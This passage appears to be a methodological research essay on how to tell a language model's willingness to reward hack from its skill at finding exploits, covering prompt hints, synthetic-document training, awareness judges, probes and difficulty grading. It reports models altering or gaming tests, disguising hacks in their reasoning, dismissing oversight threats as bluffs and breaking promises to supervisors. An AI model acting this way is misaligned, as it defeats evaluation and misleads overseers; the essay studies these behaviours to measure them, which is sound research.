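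The four prompts that moved GPT-5's cheating rate between 92% and 1% show how to separate the tendency from the ability without asking for a hack. The loosest told the model to follow the specification and pass all tests. The second left out the instruction to pass the tests, the third asked the model to look critically at the tests and explain any that were wrong, and the strictest told it to stop if it found a wrong test. Under the first two, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of one set of short programming problems. The strictest only reduced o3's rate to 33%. The prompts did not significantly change the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks.

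In a transfer test, if the starting model and the trained model both cheated about 90% of the time under a loose prompt, any difference between them under a stricter prompt would be a difference in willingness to cheat. Removing the demand to pass the tests from the loose prompts hardly changed the result, so the models also cheated without it.

An impossible task gives a model no honest way to finish, so Zhong and colleagues let models stop and flag the task for a human. On one set of impossible software repairs, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the option made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Most of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on the lack of an alternative. Gomez's tool for reporting faulty checkers also reduced hacking when combined with a written policy. A transfer test on impossible tasks thus probably overstates how often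 a model would cheat if it could report the problem.

Cheating rates also vary widely between sets of tasks. GPT-5 cheated in 76% of one set of software repairs but in only 2.9% of the short problems with the same kind of altered test. The models had more tools and files to work with in the software repairs, and Zhong and colleagues suspect that training with tools makes models more inclined to cheat when they have them. Letting a model resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised cheating from 33% to 38%, averaged over all models. A transfer test therefore has to give both models the same tools, number of submissions and feedback, or its results will also reflect differences in these conditions.

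### Knowledge implanted through documents

Researchers can also teach a model about exploits during training, so that the prompt contains nothing that could seem like encouragement. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied whether models that learn to hack in real training environments go on to misbehave in other ways. In one version of the experiment, they trained a model on synthetic documents that described exploits. In the other, they put the descriptions in the prompt. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks in which the exploits worked.

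In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Golechha, Black and Bloom reproduced both versions at the UK AI Security Institute with open-weight models. They used two sizes of Olmo 3, which has public checkpoints from every stage of training, and both sizes of GPT-OSS. Their roughly 70,000 documents imitated news articles, research papers and blog posts, and described three ways to get past the graders in the coding tasks.

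Golechha and colleagues first tested whether the models had learned about the exploits by asking them general questions about reward hacking. The models trained on the documents mentioned the three exploits 25 to 30% of the time, compared with 0 to 7% for the original models. The researchers then measured hacking on exploitable coding tasks before any reinforcement learning. When the prompt didn't describe the exploits, the document-trained models very rarely hacked and the original models never did. The researchers infer that the documents taught the models about the exploits but created very little propensity to use that knowledge without mild encouragement.

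A low hack rate after such training could also mean that the model did not recall the exploit at the right moment. A model that mentions an exploit in a quarter of its answers about reward hacking may not think of it while working on a programming problem. Golechha and colleagues also put full descriptions of the exploits in the prompt, which gave the original models the missing knowledge. The document-trained Olmo models then generally hacked no more than the original ones, so the documents seem to have added only knowledge. The document-trained GPT-OSS models hacked more than their original versions. Knowledge can't explain that difference, because both versions had the descriptions, so the documents may have made the GPT-OSS models more willing to hack.

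During reinforcement learning, however, the two Olmo models learned to hack from the documents alone, but the two GPT-OSS models failed to. In most training settings, all four learned when the prompt described the exploits, even though it also told them not to use the exploits. They also learned in a run where the researchers mistakenly combined documents and descriptions. In the documents-only runs, the GPT-OSS models probably came across the exploits too rarely in their own attempts for training to reinforce them. Reluctance is a less likely explanation, since they learned to hack in other runs despite an explicit prohibition. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* leaves out the implanted knowledge altogether.

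Documents can also change a model's tendency to hack without teaching it any exploit. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Claude models on made-up documents about Claude. One set described a Claude that often hacks its rewards, and the other described one that never does. Neither set demonstrated a hack, and both used words related to reward hacking about equally often. On a range of office-style tasks, a Haiku model hacked in 4.1% of attempts before this training, 7.2% after training on the first set and 2.9% after training on the second. For a larger model, the rates were 4.7%, 9.1% and 3.5%, respectively.

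Implanted knowledge is a less neutral hint than it seems, because a document that explains how models get past a grader also implies that models do this. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this implication alone can raise the hack rate. A researcher who wants to implant only knowledge therefore needs a control, ideally a copy of the model trained on documents that describe the same exploits but say that models don't use them. Most of the increase in hacking disappeared after Hu and colleagues put their models through realistic versions of Anthropic's later training stages.

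### Whether a hint reads as permission

The main objection to hints is that a model may take them as instructions. People usually include details in a prompt for a reason, so a model that reads about an exploit there may infer that the author wants it to use the exploit, or that the expected answer depends on it. *A Toy Environment* raises this objection against its own results and compares the hint to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun shown in the first act must go off later. A model that follows a hint for this reason is guessing what its instructions mean, so its hack rate under the hint is weak evidence of how willing it is to cheat.

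The objection is especially serious for transfer tests because the error can make a change in willingness look like a change in skill. In the worked example where training tripled the use of noticed exploits, a neutral hint gave hack rates of 20% before training and 60% after. But if the hint sounds like permission, both versions of the model might use the exploit 90% of the time and still succeed in 80% of those tries. Both hack rates would then be 72%, with no gap left to show that willingness had changed.

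A model can also take a hint as a trap. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, that a capable model may recognise a grader's preference stated in its prompt as a test and do whatever it thinks the evaluator wants. In one case they show, GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred. The released o3 may have behaved similarly in the toy environment. A commenter on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* would bet that when o3 ignores the hint, it does so largely because it thinks it is in an alignment test, since its reasoning discusses this at length. If so, its lower gaming rate is due partly to safety training changing its propensity to hack and partly to the model becoming better at recognising tests.

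Researchers have several controls for these problems, and each deals with only part of them.

#### Neutral wording

An experimenter can make the hint look like ordinary information, as EleutherAI did with its disguised clues. Hu and colleagues gave models simple Python problems with prompts that showed the grading code, including a flaw and comments describing it. The model that had read no special documents tried to exploit the flaw in 0.02% of attempts. The model trained on documents about Claude hacking tried in 0.09%, and succeeded in about a third of those. So models don't always treat a clearly disclosed flaw as an invitation to exploit it. But the problems were easy, which gave the models little reason to cheat. Hu and colleagues also did not ask them to hack, so the low rates could also reflect weak skills.

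A neutrally worded hint is easier to overlook because it blends into the prompt. If the starting model misses it more often than the trained model does, the comparison still reflects a difference in how often the models discover the exploit. The experimenter can measure this difference by asking both models afterwards to explain how the grader works.

#### Explicit prohibition

If a prompt describes the exploit and forbids its use, a model that hacks anyway can hardly be doing so because it misread the prompt as an instruction to hack. In the toy environment, the late checkpoint still gamed after being told that following the hint would be misaligned, and increasingly emphatic instructions didn't bring the rate to zero. The researchers also warned the model that some share of responses would be checked for compliance. The late checkpoint was somewhat sensitive to that share but sometimes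 followed the hint even when detection was almost certain. When another version of the prompt said that a human would read the reasoning behind any violation, the model often concluded in its reasoning that the threat was a bluff.

This last result shows that even a strict prohibition leaves room for interpretation. A model can doubt that the prompt's author means it, and such doubts may explain some of the remaining gaming. A prohibition can also draw attention to what it forbids. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites results from METR in which hacking occurred in 80% of attempts with the original prompt and in 95% when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. The increase could be chance, but the instruction didn't reduce hacking, and it may have reminded the model that there were other methods.

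Forbidding the exploit also measures something slightly different from propensity, namely how often a model breaks an explicit rule. Most deployed models work without a rule about the flaw in question. On the impossible tasks, a transfer test that used only the strictest prompt would have missed most of GPT-5's tendency to cheat. Testing both models with a neutral hint and with one that forbids the exploit gives a range of hacking rates. If a gap between the models appears in both conditions, it is unlikely to come from how they read the hint.

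#### Irrelevant hints

A model may follow a hint only because it is prominent. To test for this, an experimenter can add an equally prominent hint that doesn't affect the score. Suppose the starting model follows the rewarding hint in 30% of attempts and the irrelevant one in 20%, and the trained model follows them in 60% and 50% (invented figures). The gap is 10 points in both models, so training made the model more likely to follow hints in general but did not increase the effect of the reward.

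The toy environment comes close to this control because its cost and loss fields are as prominent as its reward field. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the companion post by Højmark and colleagues, also approximates it, using as a control a fictional European regulation that a model should care less about than the grader. For coding tasks, the equivalent would be describing an exploit that doesn't work in that environment. The rate at which a model tries it anyway would also provide a false-alarm rate, which hacking experiments usually lack.

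#### Reversed incentives

The most demanding control reverses which behaviour earns the reward. A model that is responding to the reward should then reverse its behaviour, while one responding only to the prominence of a topic should behave the same way in both conditions.

Højmark and colleagues combined this with implanted knowledge, so that the prompt would not give the test away. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic documents with opposite claims about what a grader rewards and what a rival authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers. In one experiment the choice was between two equivalent ways of writing a loop in Python, a list comprehension and a for-loop. The measure is:

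grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the rival prefers loops) − (rate of comprehensions when these preferences are swapped)

A model that isn't trying to satisfy the grader should have a gap near zero or below, even if the documents have made comprehensions more salient to it. The rival authority's preference is always the opposite of the grader's, so the measure also rules out the possibility that the model infers the user's wishes from the grader's preference.

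In another experiment, checkpoints from o3's capabilities training had promised a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish a task. The late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of attempts when its documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and in 9% when they described it as rewarding honesty. The rates for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

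These figures also show why one direction isn't enough. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had read any documents, so that condition alone would have suggested that beliefs about the grader made no difference. For the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty and promises more prominent in general. A test with only one set couldn't have separated that effect from a response to the grader, but comparing the two sets cancels most of it.

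The method also identified models with a known tendency to hack. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of GPT-OSS 120B to reward hack, and that version's grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The same kind of training changed Kimi K2.5's gap far less, which matched Redwood's impression that Kimi had learned the habit less thoroughly.

The grader gap measures how strongly a model responds to what the grader rewards, but a model can hack without responding to that. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned always to skip difficult tests, without any reasoning about the grader. Its hack rate would be high, but its gap could be small. The experiment also requires fine-tuning two copies of every model in the comparison, and fine-tuning can change skills as well as beliefs. Hu and colleagues found that training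 on synthetic documents made their models worse at writing correct Python functions, which may also have reduced their ability to hack.

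## Hack rates among attempts that show awareness of the exploit

Hints, requests and implanted documents can each change a model's behaviour in ways the experimenter did not intend. A researcher can instead leave the prompt unchanged and sort the attempts afterwards by whether the model recognised the exploit. The conditional hack rate is the hack rate among attempts that show this exploit awareness. It leaves out the noticing factor of the three-factor formula and keeps use and success. Training that made a model better at finding exploits but no more willing to use them would raise its ordinary hack rate and leave its conditional rate unchanged, while training that made it more willing would raise both.

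Calculating the conditional rate requires counting every attempt in which the model recognised the exploit, including those in which it then solved the task honestly. These honest attempts are hard to count. A hack usually leaves evidence in the submitted code, but a model that sees a flaw and ignores it may not.

### How researchers detect awareness

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A judge, usually another language model, can read this reasoning and mark whether it mentions the flaw. The reasoning shows what the model was considering, but models do not write down everything they recognise. In the benchmark by Thaman, 28% of the exploits came with no stated rationale. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, models that learned to hack under prompts forbidding it often disguised the hack in their reasoning, although nobody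 had trained them to conceal anything. They sometimes described their own hack as a way of preventing reward hacking. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term implicit reward hacking for cases in which the reasoning completely hides the exploit behind a plausible but invented route to the answer. It measures how much reasoning the model needed, so it does not have to rely on what the model wrote.

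A model can also state its awareness of exploits more often while its behaviour stays much the same. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested training methods that make a model's answer depend more on its written reasoning. On a code-repair task with flawed tests, several of these methods made the model describe its hacks much more often, but it kept hacking. A judge who saw only the reasoning might conclude that the model had become better at spotting exploits, when it had mostly started reporting them more often.

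Researchers can also question the model directly about a finished solution, as Beigi and colleagues did. Every model gets the same questions, including models that never hack, so it matters less whether a model mentions the flaw while it works. However, the question itself draws the model's attention to the flaw.

A third method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe could in principle detect awareness that doesn't appear in the model's output. But it learns to predict whatever its training labels mark, and few labels mark awareness. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tuned one copy of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers on the activations of both. Such a classifier may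 pick up any difference between the two copies.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of label strongly affects how well monitors detect shortcuts. They collected 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B and labelled each one for whether the model tried a shortcut and whether the shortcut fooled the visible tests. They then measured how often a monitor scored a shortcut attempt higher than an honest attempt at the same problem, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits were right 13% to 65% of the time, compared with 96% to nearly 100% for monitors trained on attempted shortcuts.

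The labels for attempted and successful hacks do not record whether the model noticed the exploit. If it sees the flaw and solves the problem honestly, both labels are negative, so a probe trained on them detects hacking and cannot supply the number of attempts that show awareness, which is the denominator of the hack rate. The choice of label does affect the numerator. If only successful hacks count, the rate also depends on the model's ability to carry out the exploit, so counting attempted hacks brings it closer to propensity.

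Checking any of these methods requires cases where researchers know whether the model was aware of the exploit. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) creates such cases for awareness of being tested. Its model adds a marker to its response whenever it believes it is being tested, but never mentions the test in words. Researchers could similarly train a model to emit a marker when it notices a flaw in the grader, then check whether judges, questions and probes pick out the attempts with the marker.

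Behaviour also gives some evidence that a model knows about the exploit. Roth and colleagues observe that a model that hacks once in a series of games almost always hacks again, which is unlikely to be chance. But this identifies only the models that use the exploit, and a conditional rate also depends on those that know about it but don't use it.

### Awareness over the course of training

Beigi and colleagues measured awareness in all three ways during one kind of training. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on 3,200 competitive programming problems from CodeContests. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test harness with three loopholes. They used a complete harness to check whether the solutions worked, but its results did not affect the reward. The model saw only the problem statement, so it could discover the loopholes only through its own attempts. An attempt counted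 as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete harness and less than 0.1 on the complete one.

The researchers use the name PRIME, short for "Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation", for the ability they were trying to detect. They split it into three scores, each from 0 to 5:

- Correctness self-assessment measures how clearly the model states whether a solution solves the task.
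- Proxy recognition measures how specifically it predicts what the flawed tests will accept.
- Exploit reasoning measures how fully it explains a way to pass the tests without solving the task.

Two judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning the model wrote during training and its answers to the direct questions about finished solutions. The researchers then used the answer scores to find directions in the model's activations that corresponded to each ability.

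The three scores rose in order, and all of them rose before the model began to hack regularly:

| | Direct questions | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | step 27 | step 22 |
| Proxy recognition | step 47 | step 43 |
| Exploit reasoning | step 103 | step 96 |
| Sustained hacking | step 164 | step 164 |

(The steps are those at which each measure passed a fixed threshold. For hacking, the threshold was a rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations.)

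The pass rate on the flawed harness climbed to 86%. On the complete harness it peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the hack rate rose towards 65%. The model was therefore giving up honest solutions it had already learned to write.

Awareness also predicted later hacking better than the current hack rate did. The researchers compared checkpoints by the share of cheating solutions on which all three scores were at least 4. Some checkpoints with a high share hacked in under 5% of attempts, but 20 steps later they hacked in 37%. Checkpoints with a low share that already hacked in 15 to 30% of attempts reached only 25%. In this setting, the model could recognise and explain an exploit well before it used exploits regularly.

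#### Training runs with a changed reward

At about step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward. Switching to complete tests cut hacking to 3%, while the combined score stayed near 0.73. The score also held at 0.73 when they closed all three loopholes. When they left one loophole open, the copy switched to it and within 60 steps was using it in 49 to 61% of attempts, depending on the loophole. Its ability to explain that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the loophole did. The researchers did not tell the model about any of these changes.

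The copy trained on complete tests is evidence that a model can keep the ability to hack while rarely using it. At the same point in training, it could explain cheating solutions about as well as before but hardly ever produced one. If training had removed its ability to recognise exploits, its explanation scores should have fallen along with its hack rate. A developer who looked only at the hack rate could have concluded that the model had lost the ability to cheat.

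The same separation appears between models. After identical training, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest combined score in its size range, at 0.82, but hacked in only 48% of attempts, less often than the other instruction-tuned models. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training partly suppressed hacking.

#### How much the scores can support

The direct questions are an easy test of whether a model notices the exploit, because the solution already contains it and the third question asks for a concrete mechanism by which the solution could pass despite failing the task. Llama's high score also suggests that the test is easy, since EleutherAI had rejected Llama models for being poor at finding exploits.

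The first score's name is also misleading, because a judge gives a 5 for any clear verdict with specific reasons, even a wrong one. At step 40, after this score had passed its threshold, the model still defended 82% of the cheating solutions as correct in its reasoning. By step 200 it defended 14% and acknowledged in 74% of cases that the solution failed. The score's early rise therefore partly reflects the model's growing readiness to give verdicts. Similarly, 0.73 is the share of cheats on which the model gave three clear and specific answers, not necessarily the share it judged correctly.

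Another copy, which received random rewards, raises a further doubt because its combined score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 in 70 steps. It probably lost the habit of talking about tests or began giving worse answers in general, since a model is unlikely to forget so quickly how to read a cheating program. The score may therefore reflect both a model's knowledge of exploits and its tendency to talk about tests. If so, the copy trained on complete tests kept that tendency as well as its knowledge of exploits.

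Hacking returned in 22 steps instead of 164, but this speed is also weaker evidence than it looks. The copy was still hacking in 3% of attempts when the flawed reward came back, so reinforcement learning had hacks to strengthen from the start, whereas an untrained model produces hardly any. We would expect hacking to return quickly even if the model understood nothing about the loopholes.

The activations can't settle these doubts, because the researchers derived their directions from the judges' scores. They also recorded the activations while the model assessed somebody else's solution, so the directions may not show what it considers while writing its own. Still, removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy on ordinary problems (61% before, 59% after), so whatever they represent plays some part in hacking. Removing them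 also caused more ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues do not present it as a clean remedy.

Human annotators agreed with the judges on 92% of 600 labels, which shows that the judges applied the scoring rules consistently, but not that the rules measure awareness. A more informative check compares the model's answers to direct questions with the reasoning it wrote while solving problems. Of the exploit explanations in those answers, 32.7% were missing from the reasoning. Some of that gap must be awareness the model had but didn't write down, and some is probably awareness that the questions created.

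### Hacks without any sign of awareness

Models sometimes state no awareness of a hack because they do not know they are hacking. EleutherAI found signs of this while studying how to predict exploits before they become common. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of exploits, tested it on other kinds at several points in training, and searched the reasoning behind each successful exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass".

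| Checkpoint | Successful exploits | Without exploit-related words | With exploit-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3 (75%) | 1 |
| 15 | 56 | 35 (62.5%) | 21 |
| 44 | 192 | 32 (16.7%) | 160 |

The 75% at checkpoint 6 is three hacks in four attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 99%. The later checkpoints have larger samples, though several hacks may come from the same problem. Nearly all of the growth in hacks between checkpoints 15 and 44 came from those in which the model used exploit-related words. Their number rose almost eightfold, while the number of hacks without such words hardly changed.

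EleutherAI describes the early hacks as looking accidental, since harmless reasoning happened to produce code that triggered the flaw. If that's right, the starting model's hack rate in a transfer test may consist largely of accidents, which would hide part of the rise in deliberate hacking. Measuring the hack rate only among attempts that show awareness of the exploit avoids this problem, because it leaves out any hack that the model did not recognise.

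However, hacks without these words were not necessarily accidents. A word search misses a model that describes the flaw in neutral terms, for example by noting that the checker accepts a certain value. EleutherAI's problems also contained disguised hints, and a model might follow one as though it were part of the task, using the exploit on purpose without thinking of it as cheating. But two of the ten test exploits can result from poor code alone, and EleutherAI left them out of its main analyses.

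The first exploit-related word typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 44, compared with 74% at checkpoint 15. Even deliberate hacks often began as honest attempts, so a judge who reads only the opening of the reasoning will miss many of them.

### Awareness among hacks and hacks among the aware

A test of propensity needs the hack rate among attempts that show awareness of the exploit, but studies often report how many of the hacks showed awareness instead. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto et al., 2026) gave seven AI agents three kinds of data-modelling task, each with a planted shortcut that raised the score on public test data but failed on hidden data. In one task, the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up the answers it was supposed to predict. Two judges agreed that 681 of 1,258 runs were reward hacks.

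The researchers then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, read what the agents had written in those 681 runs. In 404 of them (59.3%), the agent had identified the specific shortcut or questioned whether its method was valid. The count rises to 629 (92.4%) if it includes runs in which the agent only mentioned general worries such as overfitting.

The 59.3% is P(aware, given hacked). Propensity requires P(hacked, given aware), and that depends on how many agents noticed the shortcut in the other 577 runs, which the audit did not cover. The possible answers vary widely:

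| Awareness in the 577 other runs | All aware runs | P(hacked, given aware) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 404 | 100% |
| 30% | 577 | 70% |
| 59.3%, as in the hacks | 746 | 54% |
| All | 981 | 41% |

In the third row, the conditional rate equals the overall hack rate of 54%, so awareness would make no difference to whether an agent hacked. Zero awareness among the attempts not counted as hacks is unlikely. In one of the three tasks, the data contained no pattern to learn, and the agents often read the answers to the public test and used them to compare their models. These agents had plainly noticed that they could use the answers, but the judges did not count this as a hack if the submitted solution was clean.

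Auditing the other 577 runs in the same way would fill in the table, and it would take little extra work because the transcripts already exist. Auditing only the successful hacks can't produce a conditional rate, however careful the judges are.

### How a change in what models notice distorts the rate

Even if researchers measure awareness perfectly in every attempt, the hack rate among aware attempts can change when the model's willingness to hack doesn't, because training may change which exploits the model notices.

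Take a model that attempts 100 tasks. Before training, it notices an obvious exploit in 20 of them and uses it in 10, so its conditional hack rate is 50%. After training, it still notices those 20 and uses 10. It also notices subtler exploits in another 40 tasks and uses a quarter of them, which adds another 10 hacks. (For simplicity, every attempted exploit succeeds.)

| | Noticed before | Hacked before | Noticed after | Hacked after |
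|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious exploits | 20 | 10 (50%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Subtle exploits | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| All exploits | 20 | 10 (50%) | 60 | 20 (33%) |

The conditional rate fell from 50% to 33% while the overall hack rate doubled from 10% to 20%. The lower conditional rate doesn't show that training made the model more honest. If the model would have used a quarter of the subtle exploits before training had it known about them, it is just as willing to use each exploit as before, and the whole increase in hacking comes from discovery. It may use subtle exploits less often than obvious ones because they are more trouble to carry out or look more like cheating.

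This effect can even hide a real increase in propensity. If training had also raised the use of obvious exploits from 50% to 70% and of subtle ones from 25% to 35%, the model would hack in 14 of the 20 attempts with obvious exploits and 14 of the 40 with subtle ones. Its conditional rate would fall from 50% to 47% (28 of 60), even though it had become 40% more likely to use either kind of exploit.

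The distortion can also go the other way. If training helped the model notice more of the exploits it is most likely to use once it notices them, the conditional rate would rise without any change in the model's tendency to hack.

Selection can also affect the conditional hack rate for a single exploit, because a model that looks for a shortcut is more likely both to find one and to use it. Suppose a model looks for a shortcut in 10 of 100 attempts at the same task and, in those attempts, uses a flaw it finds 80% of the time. In the other 90 it works honestly, and would use a flaw it happened to see only 10% of the time. If it finds the flaw whenever it looks for a shortcut and never otherwise, it notices the flaw in 10 attempts and hacks in 8, a conditional rate of 80%. Now suppose training improves its code reading so much that it sees the flaw in every attempt. It then hacks in 8 + 9 =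 17 of the 100 attempts, and the conditional rate drops to 17%, even though its willingness to use the flaw has not changed in either kind of attempt.

### When models mention only the exploits they use

Another problem with judging awareness from written reasoning is that a model may be more likely to mention an exploit if it goes on to use it. It has to work out the details of a hack, often in writing, but has no need to discuss a flaw that it notices and ignores.

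Suppose a model notices an exploit in 40 of 100 attempts and uses it in 10. Its true conditional rate is 25%. If it writes about the exploit only when it uses it, a judge will find 10 aware attempts, all of them hacks, and report a rate of 100%. More generally, the judge measures:

measured conditional rate = H × a ÷ (H × a + N × b)

A model knowingly hacks in H attempts, and in N others it notices the exploit but leaves it alone. Its reasoning mentions the exploit in a share a of the first group and a share b of the second. The measured hack rate, which counts only attempts that mention the exploit, is therefore aH/(aH + bN). If a and b are equal, this matches the true rate, H/(H + N), even if the model mentions few of the exploits it sees. If a and b differ, the measured rate can be far off. With H = 10, N = 30, a = 70% and b = 20%, it is 54%, while the true rate is 25%.

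Transfer tests are especially prone to this error because training can change a and b. If b falls from 20% to 5%, perhaps because the model learns to write shorter reasoning when it works honestly, the measured rate rises from 54% to 82%. The model's propensity hasn't changed, since it notices and uses exactly as many exploits as before. Researchers can estimate a by reading known hacks, but they can't estimate b from the reasoning alone, because the reasoning doesn't show when the model noticed the flaw and wrote nothing about it.

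A prompt can change how models describe a hack without stopping them from hacking. Prasad and colleagues ran each task with an ordinary prompt and with one that told agents not to rely on shortcuts. In 238 matched pairs with usable text, the agent hacked under both prompts. Among these agents, the share that presented the shortcut as a success fell from 55.5% to 36.6% with the stricter prompt, and the share that questioned its validity rose from 9.7% to 26.5%. Awareness therefore nearly tripled if it means questioning the shortcut's validity, but hardly changed (65.2% and 63.1%) if it also includes presenting the shortcut as a success.

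Agents also differ in how they describe the same behaviour. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a success in 77.9% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 presented it as a success in 43.2% of its hacking runs and questioned its validity in 34.7%. A judge looking for admissions of cheating would therefore find far more awareness in Sonnet, although DeepSeek identified the shortcut at least as often.

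### Comparing the same exploits and asking separate questions

Researchers can remove much of the selection problem by calculating the conditional rate for each exploit separately and comparing the two models only on exploits that both notice. In the example with obvious and subtle exploits, this gives 50% before and after training, correctly showing no change in willingness. Any average across exploits has to use the same weights for both models, or differences in the mix of exploits will distort the comparison again. Rates can depend heavily on the flaw. *Invitations to Search* (2026), which tests how phrases in a prompt lead coding agents to exploit security flaws, found a rate of only 2% when an exploit required the agent to find a configuration file and understand its format.

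Comparing hack rates only within the same exploit discards data. When Jiang and colleagues evaluated their monitors, they likewise compared honest and dishonest attempts only within the same problem, and only 239 of their 315 test problems had both kinds. A transfer test loses the exploits that the starting model never notices, and training may have mattered most for these. Giving both models a neutral hint about those exploits can fill the gap, though hints have their own drawbacks. Even within a single exploit, the attempts that show awareness are still a selected group, because the model notices the flaw mainly when it is looking for one.

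To deal with disclosure bias, researchers can measure awareness with separate questions instead of relying on what the model writes while it works. For every environment, whether or not the model hacked there, they could give a fresh copy of the model the same task and grader, without a solution, and ask what the grader checks and which wrong answers it would accept. If copies identify the flaw 40% of the time and the model knowingly hacks in 10% of its attempts, the estimated hack rate given awareness is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

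A judge should score the answers against the known flaw, so that a confident wrong answer gets no credit. The question should also avoid suggesting that a flaw exists. Even then, the answers show what the model can notice when asked about the grader, so a model that never looks at the grader during its own work would appear to have seen flaws and chosen not to exploit them. Researchers could reduce this error by copying a run just before the model writes its solution and asking the copy the question. The copy has read only the files the original had read, so a model that did not open the grader would have little to report.

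Another option is to measure how likely the model is to mention a flaw, whether or not it does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes work by Aranguri that inserts sentences about being in a test into a model's output and records the probability the model assigns to them. This method distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with far fewer samples than reading full responses required, and it worked before the model had written any reasoning. Using sentences about a flaw in the grader instead would give a score for every attempt, including honest ones. The scores would need checking on models whose awareness is known, because a model may assign a high probability to such a sentence for other reasons, such as a general habit of discussing tests.

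## Grading exploits by how hard they are to find

As the example with obvious and subtle exploits suggests, researchers can sort the exploits in the held-out environments by exploit difficulty, meaning how hard an exploit is to find and carry out, and see where the hack rate rises after training. Unlike measures of awareness, this method doesn't need evidence of what the model recognised. A model that has become more willing to cheat should hack more at every level of difficulty, including where finding the exploit takes no skill. If it has instead become better at finding exploits, its hack rate should rise most on the ones it used to miss.

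### Three levels of difficulty

Suppose the held-out environments contain exploits that are all trivial to carry out but differ in how hard they are to find. The prompt describes the disclosed exploits, a careful reader of the test file would spot the moderate ones, and the model has to trace the scoring through several files to find the hard ones. Before training, the model notices the exploit in 100% of attempts at the disclosed level, 50% at the moderate level and 10% at the hard level, and it uses 30% of the exploits it notices.

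| | Disclosed | Moderate | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 15% | 3% |
| After, if propensity doubled | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| After, if discovery improved | 30% | 24% | 12% |
| After, if both changed | 60% | 48% | 24% |

Doubling the propensity doubles the hack rate at every level. In the third row, the model notices 80% of moderate exploits and 40% of hard ones, so the hack rate does not change for disclosed exploits but is 1.6 times as high for moderate ones and 4 times as high for hard ones. If propensity and discovery both changed this way, the disclosed rate would still double. Dividing the increases at the other levels by two would leave 1.6 and 4, the factors due to discovery.

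The comparison has to use ratios. In percentage points, doubling propensity adds 30, 15 and 3, from the easiest exploits to the hardest, which could look as if the model had learned to take easy exploits in particular. Better discovery adds 0, 9 and 9, which hides that it matters most for the hard exploits.

Changes in search effort can produce a distinct pattern. Suppose the model looks for flaws in half of its attempts, and when it looks, it finds every moderate exploit and a fifth of the hard ones. This gives the same 15% and 3% as before. If training makes it look every time, the rate stays at 30% for disclosed exploits but doubles to 30% for moderate ones and 6% for hard ones. Real exploits will rarely separate search effort from skill this clearly, because hard ones usually take a longer search. A more persistent model would then gain most on the hard exploits, just as a more skilled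 one would.

### When the pattern misleads

If both models read the hint at the disclosed level as permission, both may use the exploit at rates near the ceiling, which would hide a change in propensity. Researchers could add a level where the prompt doesn't mention the flaw, but the flaw is so obvious that almost any model would notice it.

When willingness varies between levels, a ceiling on the disclosed rate can make greater willingness look like better discovery, even with a neutral hint. A model might use 90% of the disclosed exploits but only 30% of the hard ones it notices, because hard ones are more work. If training makes it more willing, these figures might rise to 99% and 60%, so the disclosed rate goes up by a tenth while the hard rate doubles. Hard exploits may also look more like cheating, since an agent is unlikely to decrypt an answer file by accident. Training that makes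 a model less reluctant to cheat would then raise exploit rates most at the hard levels.

Exploits that are hard to carry out can cause the opposite error, making a gain in skill look like a greater tendency to hack. If the model succeeds in half of its tries at every level before training and in all of them afterwards, every hack rate doubles, just as it would if the tendency had doubled. The disclosed exploits therefore need to be easy to carry out. To study execution as well, researchers could disclose a second set of exploits that are easy to understand but hard to carry out, and see whether the trained model gains more on those.

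The hard levels also need many attempts. A researcher needs about 750 attempts from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 attempts, a model whose true rate is 3% has a 40% chance of never hacking, which leaves the ratio undefined.

### Fitting an item response model

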